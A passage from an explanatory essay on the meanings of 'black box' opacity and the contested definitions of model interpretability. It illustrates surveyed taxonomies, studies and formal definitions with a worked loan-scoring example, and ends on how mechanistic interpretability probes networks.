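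A loan refusal is much harder to check, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender can offer evidence about similar borrowers, but the applicant may dispute whether they are similar enough.

### A public rule that nobody can defend

Suppose the lender adds a clause to its printed rule that takes 15 points from anyone who lives in certain postcodes. The lender copied the list of postcodes from an old map of sales territories and never compared it with repayment records. An applicant with five years in her job, no late payments and a debt ratio of 40% would have scored 40 and passed. With the new clause she scores 25 and fails. She can see the whole rule, follow every step and know exactly what would have changed the result, but there is no adequate reason for the refusal.

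In the engineering sense, this is simply a bad rule and not a black box, because she knows exactly how it works. But people who encounter such a rule while it is still secret do call it a black box, and they cannot yet tell whether they object to the secrecy or to the rule. The Australian program is a real example. People could see what was wrong with its method once campaigners had publicised it.

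Even if a postcode did predict missed payments, using it in the decision might be indefensible. Chesterman points out that a judge could not give people of one race longer sentences on a statistical model's recommendation, and he thinks the same limit should apply to AI.

### How other writers divide the problem

Several writers have also divided opacity into kinds, often three, but their divisions do not match one another or the three senses used here.

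Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate company or government secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the scale at which algorithms operate. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a summary of her article on Philosophical Disquisitions, suggests different remedies for each. Legislators could undo the laws that protect secrecy, or appoint auditors. Schools could teach programming, and specialist journalists could explain technical matters to the public. If an algorithm works in a way that people cannot follow, developers would have to redesign it.

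Chesterman distinguishes proprietary, complex and natural opacity. A court can order a company to disclose a proprietary system, and experts can explain a complex one. For a naturally opaque system, such as a deep neural network, he thinks people may need new forms of explanation. Otherwise they must either accept that nobody can explain some decisions or keep machines from making them.

These two lists look alike but classify some systems differently. One example is a credit-scoring program that dozens of teams have patched over the years. Chesterman counts such systems as complex, so an expert could in principle explain them. Philosophical Disquisitions puts messy code written by large teams under Burrell's third heading, where the remedy is redesign.

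Rudin defines a model as a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. These two conditions correspond well to closed access and opaque reasoning. But her definition does not cover a public, simple rule that nobody can defend.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who is ignorant and whether they could find out. Opacity is shallow when the people affected do not know how a system reached its output but the institution using it could tell them. It is standard when the experts do not know either. It is deep when even ideal experts could not know, as with what a dataset might reveal. For example, the lender could release records of past borrowers without their names, and years later somebody could identify one of them by combining the records with another database. Nobody can rule this out in advance, because nobody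 knows what methods or data other people will have. One remedy Müller discusses is adding random noise to the data, which may protect the borrower but would not help a refused applicant.

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine distinguish access, semantic and link opacity. Access opacity means that a person cannot find the relevant parts of a system or work out what those parts do. Semantic opacity means that they cannot suitably interpret the information in the model or its steps. Link opacity arises in science, when researchers cannot learn enough from a model about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind what they are studying. A biologist who wants to know how mutations produce a disease may find a short chain of yes/no questions as opaque as a neural network, because neither describes the mechanism.

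The closest matches are as follows:

| Division | Closed access | Opaque reasoning | Unexplainable decision | No clean match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Secrecy | Scale | No category | Technical illiteracy |
| Chesterman | Proprietary | Natural | A possible harm, not a kind of opacity | Complex |
| Rudin | Proprietary | Too complicated | No category | None |
| Müller | Shallow | Standard | The concern behind opacity in general | Deep |
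| Facchini and Termine | Part of access | Part of access, and semantic | No category | Link |

Technical illiteracy and complex opacity do not fit any of the three meanings because they depend on the person's training. The problem of an applicant who can't understand a thirty-term formula resembles opaque reasoning, but she can hire a statistician to explain it.

None of the five lists treats unexplainable decisions as a separate kind. Chesterman comes closest when he describes how opacity can produce inferior decisions, hide impermissible ones and make others illegitimate. The legitimacy of a court judgment, for example, depends on the judge's reasoning as well as the result.

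A simpler division also has unclear boundaries. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates accidental opacity, which people can and should reduce, from opacity intrinsic to some models, which people can only manage. It classes secrecy, poor documentation and badly designed interfaces as accidental, and treats the opacity of training as closely related to these. Stein and Raidl, by contrast, argued that some of the opacity of training may be impossible to remove.

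### The case for a single problem

Facchini and Termine have a good argument for treating closed access and opaque reasoning as one problem. They regard secrecy, lack of skill and complexity as three causes of access opacity. A loan applicant is equally unable to tell how much a late payment counts against her if the lender hides the penalty, prints it in notation she cannot read, or uses a network that spreads the payment's effect over billions of weights.

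They find the same mixture of causes in training data. A developer may withhold the data, or the collection may be too large for anyone to check. If the system learned from the open web, it may be impossible to reconstruct what influenced it. The developer may also have converted the data into numbers that nobody can convert back. Only the first is secrecy, but any of the four can leave an auditor unable to say what the system learned from.

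This account explains why people use the same words for such different complaints. It also covers technical illiteracy, which the three senses split awkwardly between the applicant and her statistician. But the causes still matter to anyone who wants to fix the problem. A court order would reveal the hidden penalty, and an hour with a statistician would clear up the notation, but neither would make the network easier to follow. Facchini and Termine could accept all this, so the disagreement on these two senses is largely about whether to count problems by their causes or their effects.

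The disagreement about unexplainable decisions is more substantial. Link opacity concerns why a pattern holds in the world, which is a separate question from whether a decision should rely on it. A person can understand a pattern perfectly and still object to its use, as a mother might object to a deduction for maternity leave. The lender might also be justified in relying on a well-tested pattern whose causes economists had not worked out.

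### As many problems as people have questions

Zednik counts the problems differently. He treats opacity as a person's lack of the knowledge they need for their role, and uses a set of questions from the cognitive scientist David Marr to work out what that knowledge is.

A bank teller asks *what* the system does, so that she can enter an applicant's details correctly. A loan officer, an examiner and an applicant usually ask *why* the system does what it does, meaning which facts about the world it responds to. The examiner, for example, might want to know whether it has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Engineers ask *how* the system turns inputs into outputs, because they have to correct it. They may also ask *where* in the hardware a process happens. An applicant may ask where in the world her data are stored, since privacy law differs between countries.

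Zednik concludes that it may be better to speak of "many Black Box Problems". He also argues that people can explain why a system does something by looking at its surroundings. In a famous and probably untrue story, a network learns to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones using photographs that show friendly tanks only in sunshine and enemy tanks only under cloud. Someone who discovers that the network relies on the weather has learned why it gives its answers, without knowing how its weights produce them.

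Zednik's analysis shows what a particular person needs better than a fixed list of three does, and it explains why publishing code so often disappoints people who didn't want code. But Zednik treats every black-box complaint as a lack of knowledge, and the applicant with the penalised postcode doesn't lack any. If she asks which pattern in the world the penalty tracks, the lender can truthfully say that it tracks an old sales map, and that answer strengthens her complaint.

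Müller offers a more helpful account, in which the demand for reasons is what the different kinds of opacity have in common. He holds that someone who asks "why?" about a decision wants a justification as well as a cause, and that people worry about opacity because they expect one another to justify what they do. But an engineer who wants to repair a faulty network may not care whether its decisions are justified, so this does not explain every complaint either.

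*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the technical problem of understanding a model and the ethical problems of using it to make decisions about patients. It argues that doctors can address the ethical problems without solving the technical one. If that is right, unexplainable decisions need a different remedy from opaque reasoning.

### When the system changes

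These divisions mostly describe a system at one moment. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers what happens when a developer updates the system. Two hypothetical applicants each have five years in the job, one late payment and a debt ratio of 36%. The first applies in May, scores 32 and gets a loan. In June the lender retrains its rule on newer records, and the penalty for a late payment rises from 10 points to 14. The second applicant then applies, scores 28 and is refused.

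She can find the four-point difference at once by comparing two printed rules, but if the lender uses a large network, even experts might be unable to say why the new version treats the same facts differently. Hatherley calls this update opacity. It can involve any of the three complaints: the lender may conceal the update, publish two versions that nobody can compare, or have no good reason for treating identical applicants differently. Ordinary explanations of a single decision do not help much, because they describe only the current version.

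Better average performance does not remove the problem. Suppose the old version judged 900 of 1,000 test applicants correctly and the new one judges 940 correctly. The new version could have corrected 85 of the 100 earlier mistakes while making 45 new ones. Hatherley discusses a measure called the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps. Here it is 855 out of 900, or 95%. A loan officer who had learned when to trust the old version would have no warning of which 45 judgments had become wrong. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates disrupted users' expectations and made people and models perform worse together until the users adjusted.

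### When one remedy gets in the way of another

Because the complaints have different remedies, solving one can expose or worsen another. A lender that publishes a network with 7 billion weights may claim to be transparent, although an applicant it rejected knows no more about the reason than before. Publication might still help her indirectly, because a journalist or researcher could run the network on thousands of invented applicants and discover a pattern that no single applicant could see.

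Replacing the network with the short rule would make the reasoning easy to follow for anyone allowed to see it. It might also make the lender more eager to hide the rule, since a competitor can copy four numbers more easily than train a network. The simpler rule would then help the lender's staff but not the applicant, who still couldn't see it.

Explanations can have a similar effect. If a lender can satisfy the law by explaining its decisions, it can argue that nobody needs to see the model. Legal scholars raised this objection to drafts of the EU's AI Act. They worried that transparency would come to mean the company's own account of itself, in which it chooses what to mention and has an interest in looking good. Different explanation methods can identify different factors in the same decision, so a lender could try several and send the applicant the least embarrassing result. Without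 access to the model, she could not check whether it was true.

The danger comes from accepting an explanation *instead of* access. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation and also required companies to give disputed secrets to a court or regulator. The applicant can then receive a short explanation she understands, while someone with the right training and legal powers checks it against the system. This works less well when the system is a network that the examiner cannot follow either. The examiner can test whether the explanation predicts the network's other decisions, but may be unable to confirm that it describes how the network reached this one.

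### Which change would end the complaint?

One way to tell the complaints apart is to ask which single change would satisfy the person complaining: seeing the system's internals, being able to follow them, or getting a reason for its decision.

Showing the applicant the short, hidden rule may be enough. But neither further disclosure nor a letter justifying the lender's policy would help an engineer who already has all the weights of a network and cannot find the cause of an error. The engineer needs a network that people can follow, or better tools for studying this one.

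The applicant with the penalised postcode already knows the rule and understands it, so only a reason for it would satisfy her. The lender has none, so it should remove the penalty. A person refused by a secret network may need more than one change. She could not understand the network's weights if the lender disclosed them, and replacing the network with a simple model would not help her if the lender kept that model secret. A checkable reason for her refusal might satisfy her without either change, but it would not satisfy a regulator who wanted to know how the network treated everyone else.

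People's answers may also change once they have seen more. An applicant who demands to see a secret rule may believe secrecy is her only complaint until the lender shows her the rule and she discovers the postcode penalty.

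## Can "interpretable" be defined precisely?

People who object to a network that nobody can follow usually ask for an "interpretable" model instead. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed out that the word had "no formal technical meaning". Researchers regularly claimed that one kind of model was interpretable and another was not, but few said what they meant. Lipton considered whether they shared an unwritten definition but concluded that the term was ill-defined, which would mean that their claims only looked scientific. The papers he read gave different reasons for wanting interpretable models and attributed different properties to them.

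Researchers have since proposed many definitions, some of them mathematical. The definitions still disagree about which models qualify.

### Five aims behind one word

Lipton found five aims in the literature on interpretability. Some researchers wanted to trust a model, and others hoped it would suggest causal relationships in the world. Some wanted to know whether it would keep working when conditions changed, which he called transferability. Some wanted it to give a human decision maker more information than a prediction alone. The rest wanted to check that its decisions were fair and ethical.

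A model can serve one of these aims and fail another. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained credit models with logistic regression, a weighted sum like the loan rule, and cited interpretability as one reason. The factors included a borrower's debt ratio and number of late payments. Lipton notes that borrowers could improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. People could understand the model, but its predictions could become unreliable once borrowers learned how to raise their scores.

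Even "trust" has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is usually right, a good test record is enough and nobody has to look inside. A loan officer might want to know that the model makes mistakes only on applications she would also get wrong, since letting it decide would then add no mistakes. Someone else may feel more comfortable with a model she understands, whether or not that understanding is useful.

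Lipton thought people ask for interpretability when a model's training objective leaves out something they care about. A lender can easily score a model on how well it predicts repayment, but it can't easily write a formula for ethical lending. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. A lender that is unsure of the default rate among new customers can put a margin of error on its estimate, but it has no estimate at all for something it has never thought about, such as how its model treats people returning from parental leave. Doshi-Velez and Kim think nobody needs an explanation from a system that sorts letters by postcode, because people have studied the problem well and tested the solutions in use.

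### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton separated accounts of how a model works, which he called transparency, from explanations added afterwards. He divided transparency into three kinds.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a step in a medical model checks whether the patient's blood pressure is over 150. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it will arrive at a single solution.

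These criteria rank models differently. The table compares the lender's rule with three other models the lender might use. One is a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A complete tree 20 questions deep contains just over a million questions (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 524,288), but each applicant answers only 20.

| Model | Size | Work for one applicant | Does each part have a plain meaning? | Does training lead to one best model? |
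|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's rule | 4 numbers | 6 operations | Yes | Yes, if the data are varied enough |
| Decision tree, 20 questions deep | 1,048,575 questions | 20 comparisons | Yes, if the facts do | Not usually |
| Weighted sum of 1,000 facts | 1,001 numbers | 2,000 operations | Yes, if the facts do | Yes, if the data are varied enough |
| Network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 1 output | 11 numbers | 18 operations | No | Not usually |

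A person who does one operation a second could run an applicant through the tree in 20 seconds, but would need 33 minutes for the weighted sum. But she could read all 1,001 numbers in the weighted sum in 17 minutes, while reading all the tree's questions would take her 12 days nonstop. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work that a single prediction takes.

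The little network is smaller than both and takes even less work than the tree, but its 11 numbers have no obvious meaning. Suppose one hidden unit subtracts 2.1 for each late payment. The applicant still can't tell how a late payment affects her result, because the unit's total may already be below zero, in which case it counts as zero, and the output may count the unit for or against her.

Lipton concludes that weighted sums, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of the human mind keep disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

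Decomposability can also mislead, because the meaning of a weight depends on what else is in the model. Lipton's example is a model that predicts who will catch flu. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people have had the vaccine, and 10% of them catch flu, compared with 15% of the other 200. Among 1,000 young people, 200 have had it, and 2% of them catch flu, compared with 3% of the rest. The vaccine lowers the risk in both groups. But across both groups combined, 8.4% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 5.4% of unvaccinated people, so a model that leaves out age gives vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk. That weight is easy to read, but someone who took it as advice would wrongly skip the vaccine.

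Weighted sums often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can usually take raw data. The processed inputs may no longer mean anything to a reader. According to Lipton, a developer may therefore have to choose between a model whose training she understands and one whose inputs she understands.

Post-hoc explanations give information about an output without necessarily showing how the model produced it. For example, a program might point to similar past cases or generate a sentence of justification. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in this way. He also warns that developers trying to meet the demand for explanations may produce plausible but misleading ones. He advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they are using and show that the model meets it.

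### Definitions based on what people can do

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they can understand. They admit that this definition relies on the word "explain", which has no formal definition either, and they propose to settle the matter by experiment.

Researchers had until then supported claims of interpretability in two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in practice and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared that a class of models, such as weighted sums with few terms, was interpretable, and then looked for the most accurate model in the class. Doshi-Velez and Kim say both approaches rest on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

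They describe three better ways to test interpretability. The most convincing, and most expensive, is to test people on the real task. The lender could give its loan officers an explanation of each decision and measure whether they catch more errors, using explanations written by colleagues as a baseline. A cheaper way is to give members of the public simplified tasks. A participant might see the loan rule and the figures 3, 2 and 40 and have to predict the model's answer, whether or not it is a good one. Another task might be to say what would need to change for the applicant to pass. The cheapest way involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of terms in the rule. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that people do better with fewer terms.

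*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) likewise argues that only experiments with people can answer questions such as how few terms a model should have or how long an explanation may be. Researchers have since run many such experiments.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that enough experiments would show what makes a model interpretable. They imagined a grid with a row for each real task and a column for each method, which researchers could use to work out which tasks have similar requirements. They guessed that the important factors would include the user's expertise, how much time she has, and whether she wants to know about the whole model or one case. But each cell needs its own experiment, so ten tasks and ten methods would take a hundred experiments, many with doctors or lawyers as participants.

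Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, also began by calling interpretability "a broad, poorly defined concept". They thought it was hardly different from statistics in its most general form, and they narrowed it to the use of machine-learning models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Under this definition, understanding the model is only a means of learning about borrowers.

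Suppose an analyst studies a lender's network and reports that late payments matter less for people who have been in their jobs a long time. The report could be wrong because the network learned something false about borrowers, which Murdoch and colleagues would call poor predictive accuracy, or because the analyst misdescribed what the network learned, which they call poor descriptive accuracy. The report must also be relevant, meaning that it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. In genetics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. Murdoch and colleagues define relevance in words and leave it to the audience to judge.

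Other definitions differ over what a person has to understand. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, lists several. Biran and Cotton call a system interpretable if people can understand its operations, while Miller defines interpretability as how well a person can understand its decisions in a given context. AlphaGo's unexpected move against Lee Sedol made sense only in hindsight, so it eventually meets Miller's definition but still not Biran and Cotton's.

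People who use the word at work don't agree on it either. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on language-processing software, most of them in industry and the rest at universities. Seven said that "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. Ten said that explainability was about a model's output, and ten that interpretability was about understanding its internals. At least two people must therefore have treated the words as interchangeable and still given "interpretability" its own meaning. One interviewee's definition of interpretability included knowing how training updates the weights. Usage varied more among the academics than among the people in industry. Interviews with 15 of the 94 people approached can't show how common each usage is, but they show that specialists can misunderstand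 one another because they use these words differently.

### Mathematical definitions

A mathematical definition of "interpretable" would let two people who disagree about whether a model qualifies work out who is right, but the existing definitions measure quite different things.

In 2020 the computer scientist Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared kinds of model by how hard it is for a *computer* to answer questions about single decisions, such as how few facts would have to change to reverse a refusal. Suppose the lender uses 30 yes/no facts. If its model is a weighted sum, a computer can rank the changes by how many points each would add, then make them in that order, largest first, until the applicant passes. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so in the worst case every known method may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number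 of facts. Thirty facts already have more than a billion combinations.

By this measure, weighted sums and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks with several layers, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. This supports what many researchers had assumed. Whether weighted sums are more interpretable than trees depends on the question being asked. The measure describes how a computer's work grows as models of a given kind get larger. It doesn't show whether a loan officer would find the network with 11 numbers harder to understand than the tree with a million questions.

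Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, put the person into the definition. Roughly, a model is interpretable to someone if she can predict what it will do. Their formal condition, which they call inference equivariance, compares two routes from the model's input to a conclusion in her own terms. She can run the model and translate its output, or she can translate the input and reach a conclusion herself. The routes must agree for every input *x*:

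translate(model(*x*)) = person(translate(*x*))

When the loan rule receives 3, 2 and 40, it gives 16, which translates as "refused". A loan officer who reads "three years in the job, two late payments, debts at 40%" also says "refused", so both routes give the same result. The applicant herself might reach a different one. Suppose the lender counts any payment a day late, while she counts only those a month late. She thinks she has none, works out a score of 36 and expects approval. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require a translation to preserve concepts, so that a word and its translation apply to exactly the same things. For example, "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

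On this definition, a model can be interpretable to one person and not to another. It can also be partly interpretable, if the person predicts it correctly for only some inputs. To be sure that she is always right, somebody has to check every possible input. This is easy for the loan rule, which has 108,171 possible inputs, given 0 to 50 years in the job, 0 to 20 late payments and whole-number debt ratios from 0 to 100. But a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues are right that nobody can check the condition directly, but they mistakenly say that 10³⁰ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the image would need to be about 17 by 17 pixels to have more possible versions than that.

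Their solution is to reduce the input to a few concepts that contain everything relevant to the output. Suppose the lender's system reads an applicant's letter, extracts the three figures and decides from those alone. A tester can then check the 108,171 combinations of figures instead of every possible letter. This tests how the system decides from the figures, but not how it extracts them. The tester still has to find out whether the system's "late payments" are what a person would call late payments in future letters.

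In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, an overlapping group (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) concluded that predicting a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". They note that a person can predict every output without understanding how the model works inside. For instance, the consumer group discussed earlier could predict each of the lender's decisions with a formula of its own, but it didn't know how many points the lender deducted for a late payment.

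The 2026 paper adds three conditions. The model should keep only the information the task needs, give its concepts the same meaning the person does, and belong to a class of models she can reason about. If she can think only in weighted sums, the model has to be a weighted sum. The paper calls these conditions symmetries, a mathematical term for changes that leave something important unchanged.

These conditions rule out much of current practice. The paper disqualifies traditional feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the input features, because it does not guarantee a reduction to a few relevant concepts. Yet everyone Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had used at least one of two popular feature attribution methods. Most were dissatisfied with the methods they had, so they might accept the exclusion, but a definition that excludes the most common tools will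 have trouble becoming widely accepted.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further and make the definition depend openly on assumptions about the user. They work through the case of a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three premises:

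- It agrees with her about what each concept means.
- Its output depends only on those concepts. If it calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference.
- It combines the concepts in ways she can manage, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

These premises lead to measures of how far a model falls short. A developer can penalise the shortfall during training, or design a model that cannot fall short. Different premises lead to a different theory, just as changing Euclid's postulates leads to a different geometry.

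They report that language models built in this way performed as well as equivalent ordinary ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. If that holds up, it matters a great deal to a lender choosing between a network and a short rule. But the result concerns interpretability for their formal user, who can judge that an object is round to a degree of 0.9 and small to a degree of 0.3, and multiply the two to find that it is "small and round" to a degree of 0.27. Few loan applicants think like this, so a model could satisfy all the premises for the formal user and still baffle an applicant.

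Another approach measures the explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use description length, which is the number of bits (yes/no digits) needed to write something down. The total cost of explaining a model has two parts:

Total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose a rule explaining the lender's network takes 100 bits to write and wrongly predicts the network's decision for 5 of 1,000 past applicants. Picking out one applicant in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so correcting the five mistakes adds about 50 bits, for a total of about 150. That is still shorter than an explanation that takes 300 bits and makes no mistakes. Instead of adding the two lengths, Gauderis and colleagues ask the user how much error she will accept and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.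 She gets the 100-bit rule if she accepts five mistakes and the 300-bit explanation if she accepts none.

They also require the explanation to describe each part of the model well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part does, within the accepted error. This rules out explanations that correctly predict the model's outputs but are unrelated to its mechanism, as well as empty descriptions, such as calling a part "a mathematical function".

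They acknowledge that the length of the explanation is the weak point, because it depends on the reader. A loan officer understands the two words "debt ratio", but an applicant may need a paragraph of explanation. So they measure the model's structure instead, and argue that, under certain conditions, compressing it also shortens the human explanation. A short explanation is not always easy to understand, though, as the population formula described earlier shows.

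Physicists have proposed a broader, non-mathematical definition. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's structure. They count access as part of it, along with published code, documentation and whether somebody else could retrain the model. On their scale, proprietary models that users cannot examine rank last, below deep neural networks. Publishing the lender's secret rule would therefore move it from among the least interpretable models to among the most interpretable.

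This scale makes sense for scientists, who can't build on a colleague's model unless they can see it. It is less useful to a regulator, because a low rank could result from either closed access or opaque reasoning.

Gambhir and colleagues reserve "explainability" for connecting a model to existing scientific knowledge. For example, astronomers describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with formulas fitted to simulations. They understand the formulas but cannot explain why the density curves have that shape. In this sense, nobody can explain a model without first interpreting it to some extent. Lipton's post-hoc explanations do not require this, and the people in the interview study mostly used "explainability" for the reasons behind a particular output. Gambhir and colleagues call their own ranking subjective and leave open whether their definitions are good.

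### Is a definition for one kind of user enough?

According to Barbiero and colleagues, a 2023 textbook by the computer scientist Kevin Murphy claims that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They disagree and define it relative to a user.

Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of definition. If a universal definition must give every model a single score that holds for everyone, Murphy's claim is very plausible. The ranking of the four models in the earlier table already depends on the criterion, even before considering who the user is. But a definition can be precise and still include the user as a variable, just as a shoe's fit depends on the foot but can be measured.

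Much of the vagueness goes away once people say what they want the model for, who has to understand it, and whether that person has to understand the whole model, a part of it, one decision or its training. For example, a lender could test the claim that its loan officers can predict the model's decision on an ordinary application within a minute.

There is still no agreed way to measure whether a person understands something. The experimental tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim list may give different answers. To predict the decision on one applicant, a loan officer would much rather follow the tree's 20 questions than add up the sum's 1,000 terms. But if she has to say how much a late payment counts against applicants in general, she can read the answer from one number in the sum, whereas late payments may appear in thousands of places in the tree, with different consequences in each. Whether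 researchers reported that people understand the tree or the sum better would therefore depend on which task they chose.

The mathematical definitions don't solve this. The 2026 paper on symmetries describes the user by the kinds of model she can hold in her head, such as weighted sums or models with few terms, and takes these as given. That is a reasonable way to start a theory, but it still needs the experiments to find out what real loan officers can hold in their heads. Barbiero and various colleagues have also produced three different definitions, one with a single condition, one with four conditions and one with three premises, so even the precise definitions haven't yet settled what the word means.

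### What the vagueness costs

Without a precise definition of "interpretable", people can't compare results. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how anyone should compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few example cases. Each is simple in its own way, and a researcher can publish either as an advance in interpretability. Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that the lack of clear terms and accepted guidelines made interpretability methods harder to adopt. Those in industry also had trouble working out what the EU's AI Act required of them.

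The vagueness of "interpretable" also helps anyone who wants to make an impressive claim. A lender that advertises an "interpretable" model may mean that its engineers can name each input, but an applicant will probably think somebody can tell her why she was refused. The lender hasn't lied, and she can't hold it to what she understood.

Doshi-Velez and Kim point to fairness and privacy, where research flourished after people wrote down formal definitions. In the case of fairness, the definitions turned out to conflict. For example, a lender might have two groups of 100 applicants, in which 80 people and 50 people respectively would repay. The lender refuses 10% of the good borrowers and 80% of the bad ones in both groups, so it treats the groups alike by one definition. It refuses 24 people in the group with more good borrowers, two-thirds of whom would have defaulted, and 45 in the other,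 89% of whom would have defaulted. The lender therefore treats the groups differently by a second definition, which compares how often refusals are correct. Researchers have proved that no rule can satisfy both definitions when the groups repay at different rates, except in special cases such as a rule that makes no mistakes. Lenders and regulators had been choosing between these definitions without noticing, and the formal work made that choice visible, though it didn't settle what fairness is.

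Formal definitions of interpretability might do the same, for instance by showing that a model can't be easy for both the engineer and the applicant to understand. They are less likely to capture everything people want the word to mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves say that people want interpretable models when they can't fully specify what could go wrong. If the lender could specify the possible failures, it could test for them directly, as Krishnan recommended. A developer could also improve an interpretability score without helping anybody, for example by cutting terms from a rule until it looked simple.

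A science can be useful without agreed definitions of its main terms. Biologists, for example, have never settled on one definition of a species. Testing whether two animals can breed together doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, so biologists who study different organisms use different definitions and say which one they are using. Lipton asked computer scientists to do essentially the same with "interpretable".

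Without a general definition of "interpretable", researchers can show whether a particular group of people can follow a particular model, but they can't prove that a large neural network will remain impossible to follow whatever methods people invent. Mathematicians were once in a similar position with algorithms, which people had used for many centuries before Alan Turing and others defined them precisely in the 1930s. Mathematicians needed the definition to prove that no algorithm could ever solve certain problems, because such a proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet.

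## Can a fully visible model be understood?

Some people assume that anyone with enough skill and patience can understand a model once it is open. Others think people will never understand neural networks, however much of them they can see. Many researchers take neither view and regard today's ignorance as normal for a young science. Experiments can partly answer how well people follow an open model, and researchers have tested what people do with full access, starting with models far simpler than a neural network.

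### What people do with a model they can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the loan rule, was a weighted sum. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, and whether people saw its weights or only its predicted price. The versions were functionally identical, so any difference in how people used them came from what they saw.

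People who saw the weights of a two-fact model were better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have improved their own estimates, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. In one such case, the model overpriced a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because each bathroom added so much to its estimate. The researchers think the extra information probably overloaded people.

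The same thing could happen at the lender. An applicant with 30 years in his job, 5 late payments and a debt ratio of 40% scores 50 + 60 − 50 − 20 = 40, so he passes. A loan officer who checks the sum will find every step correct, but she may be too busy checking it to ask whether the lender should approve someone who has just missed five payments in a row.

This is evidence against the idea that access is enough, because few models are easier to read than a weighted sum of two facts. The participants understood how the model calculated its prices but didn't know when to distrust it, which takes some knowledge of apartments as well as of the formula. Professional valuers might have done better.

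*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* reports experiments on what makes a readable model hard to use. Participants read rules about an imaginary alien's tastes in food or responses to medicine, then predicted an outcome, checked a suggested one, or said whether a change in the facts would alter it. Rules that defined a new term and used it elsewhere slowed people down more than rules that repeated the same facts. A neural network consists largely of undefined intermediate terms of this kind.

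### How researchers take a network apart

In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, the vision researcher Thomas Fel prefers to call a network a "glass box", because researchers can see all the numbers but don't yet know what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper cites Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, who compares this to reconstructing a program from the machine code that a computer runs.

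Researchers first look for features, which are recognisable things the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image. They then trace how the weights connect features into a circuit, the smallest part of the network that performs a given task. Finally, they change something inside the network to test whether the circuit does what they think.

Suppose an engineer guesses that the earlier unit, which combines late payments with the debt ratio, causes the lender's network to refuse people. For the refused applicant, the unit's value is 10. The engineer sets it to 0, changes nothing else and runs the rest of the network. If the network now approves the applicant, the refusal depended on that unit in this case. If the network still refuses the applicant, the unit may be irrelevant, or another unit may have the same effect.

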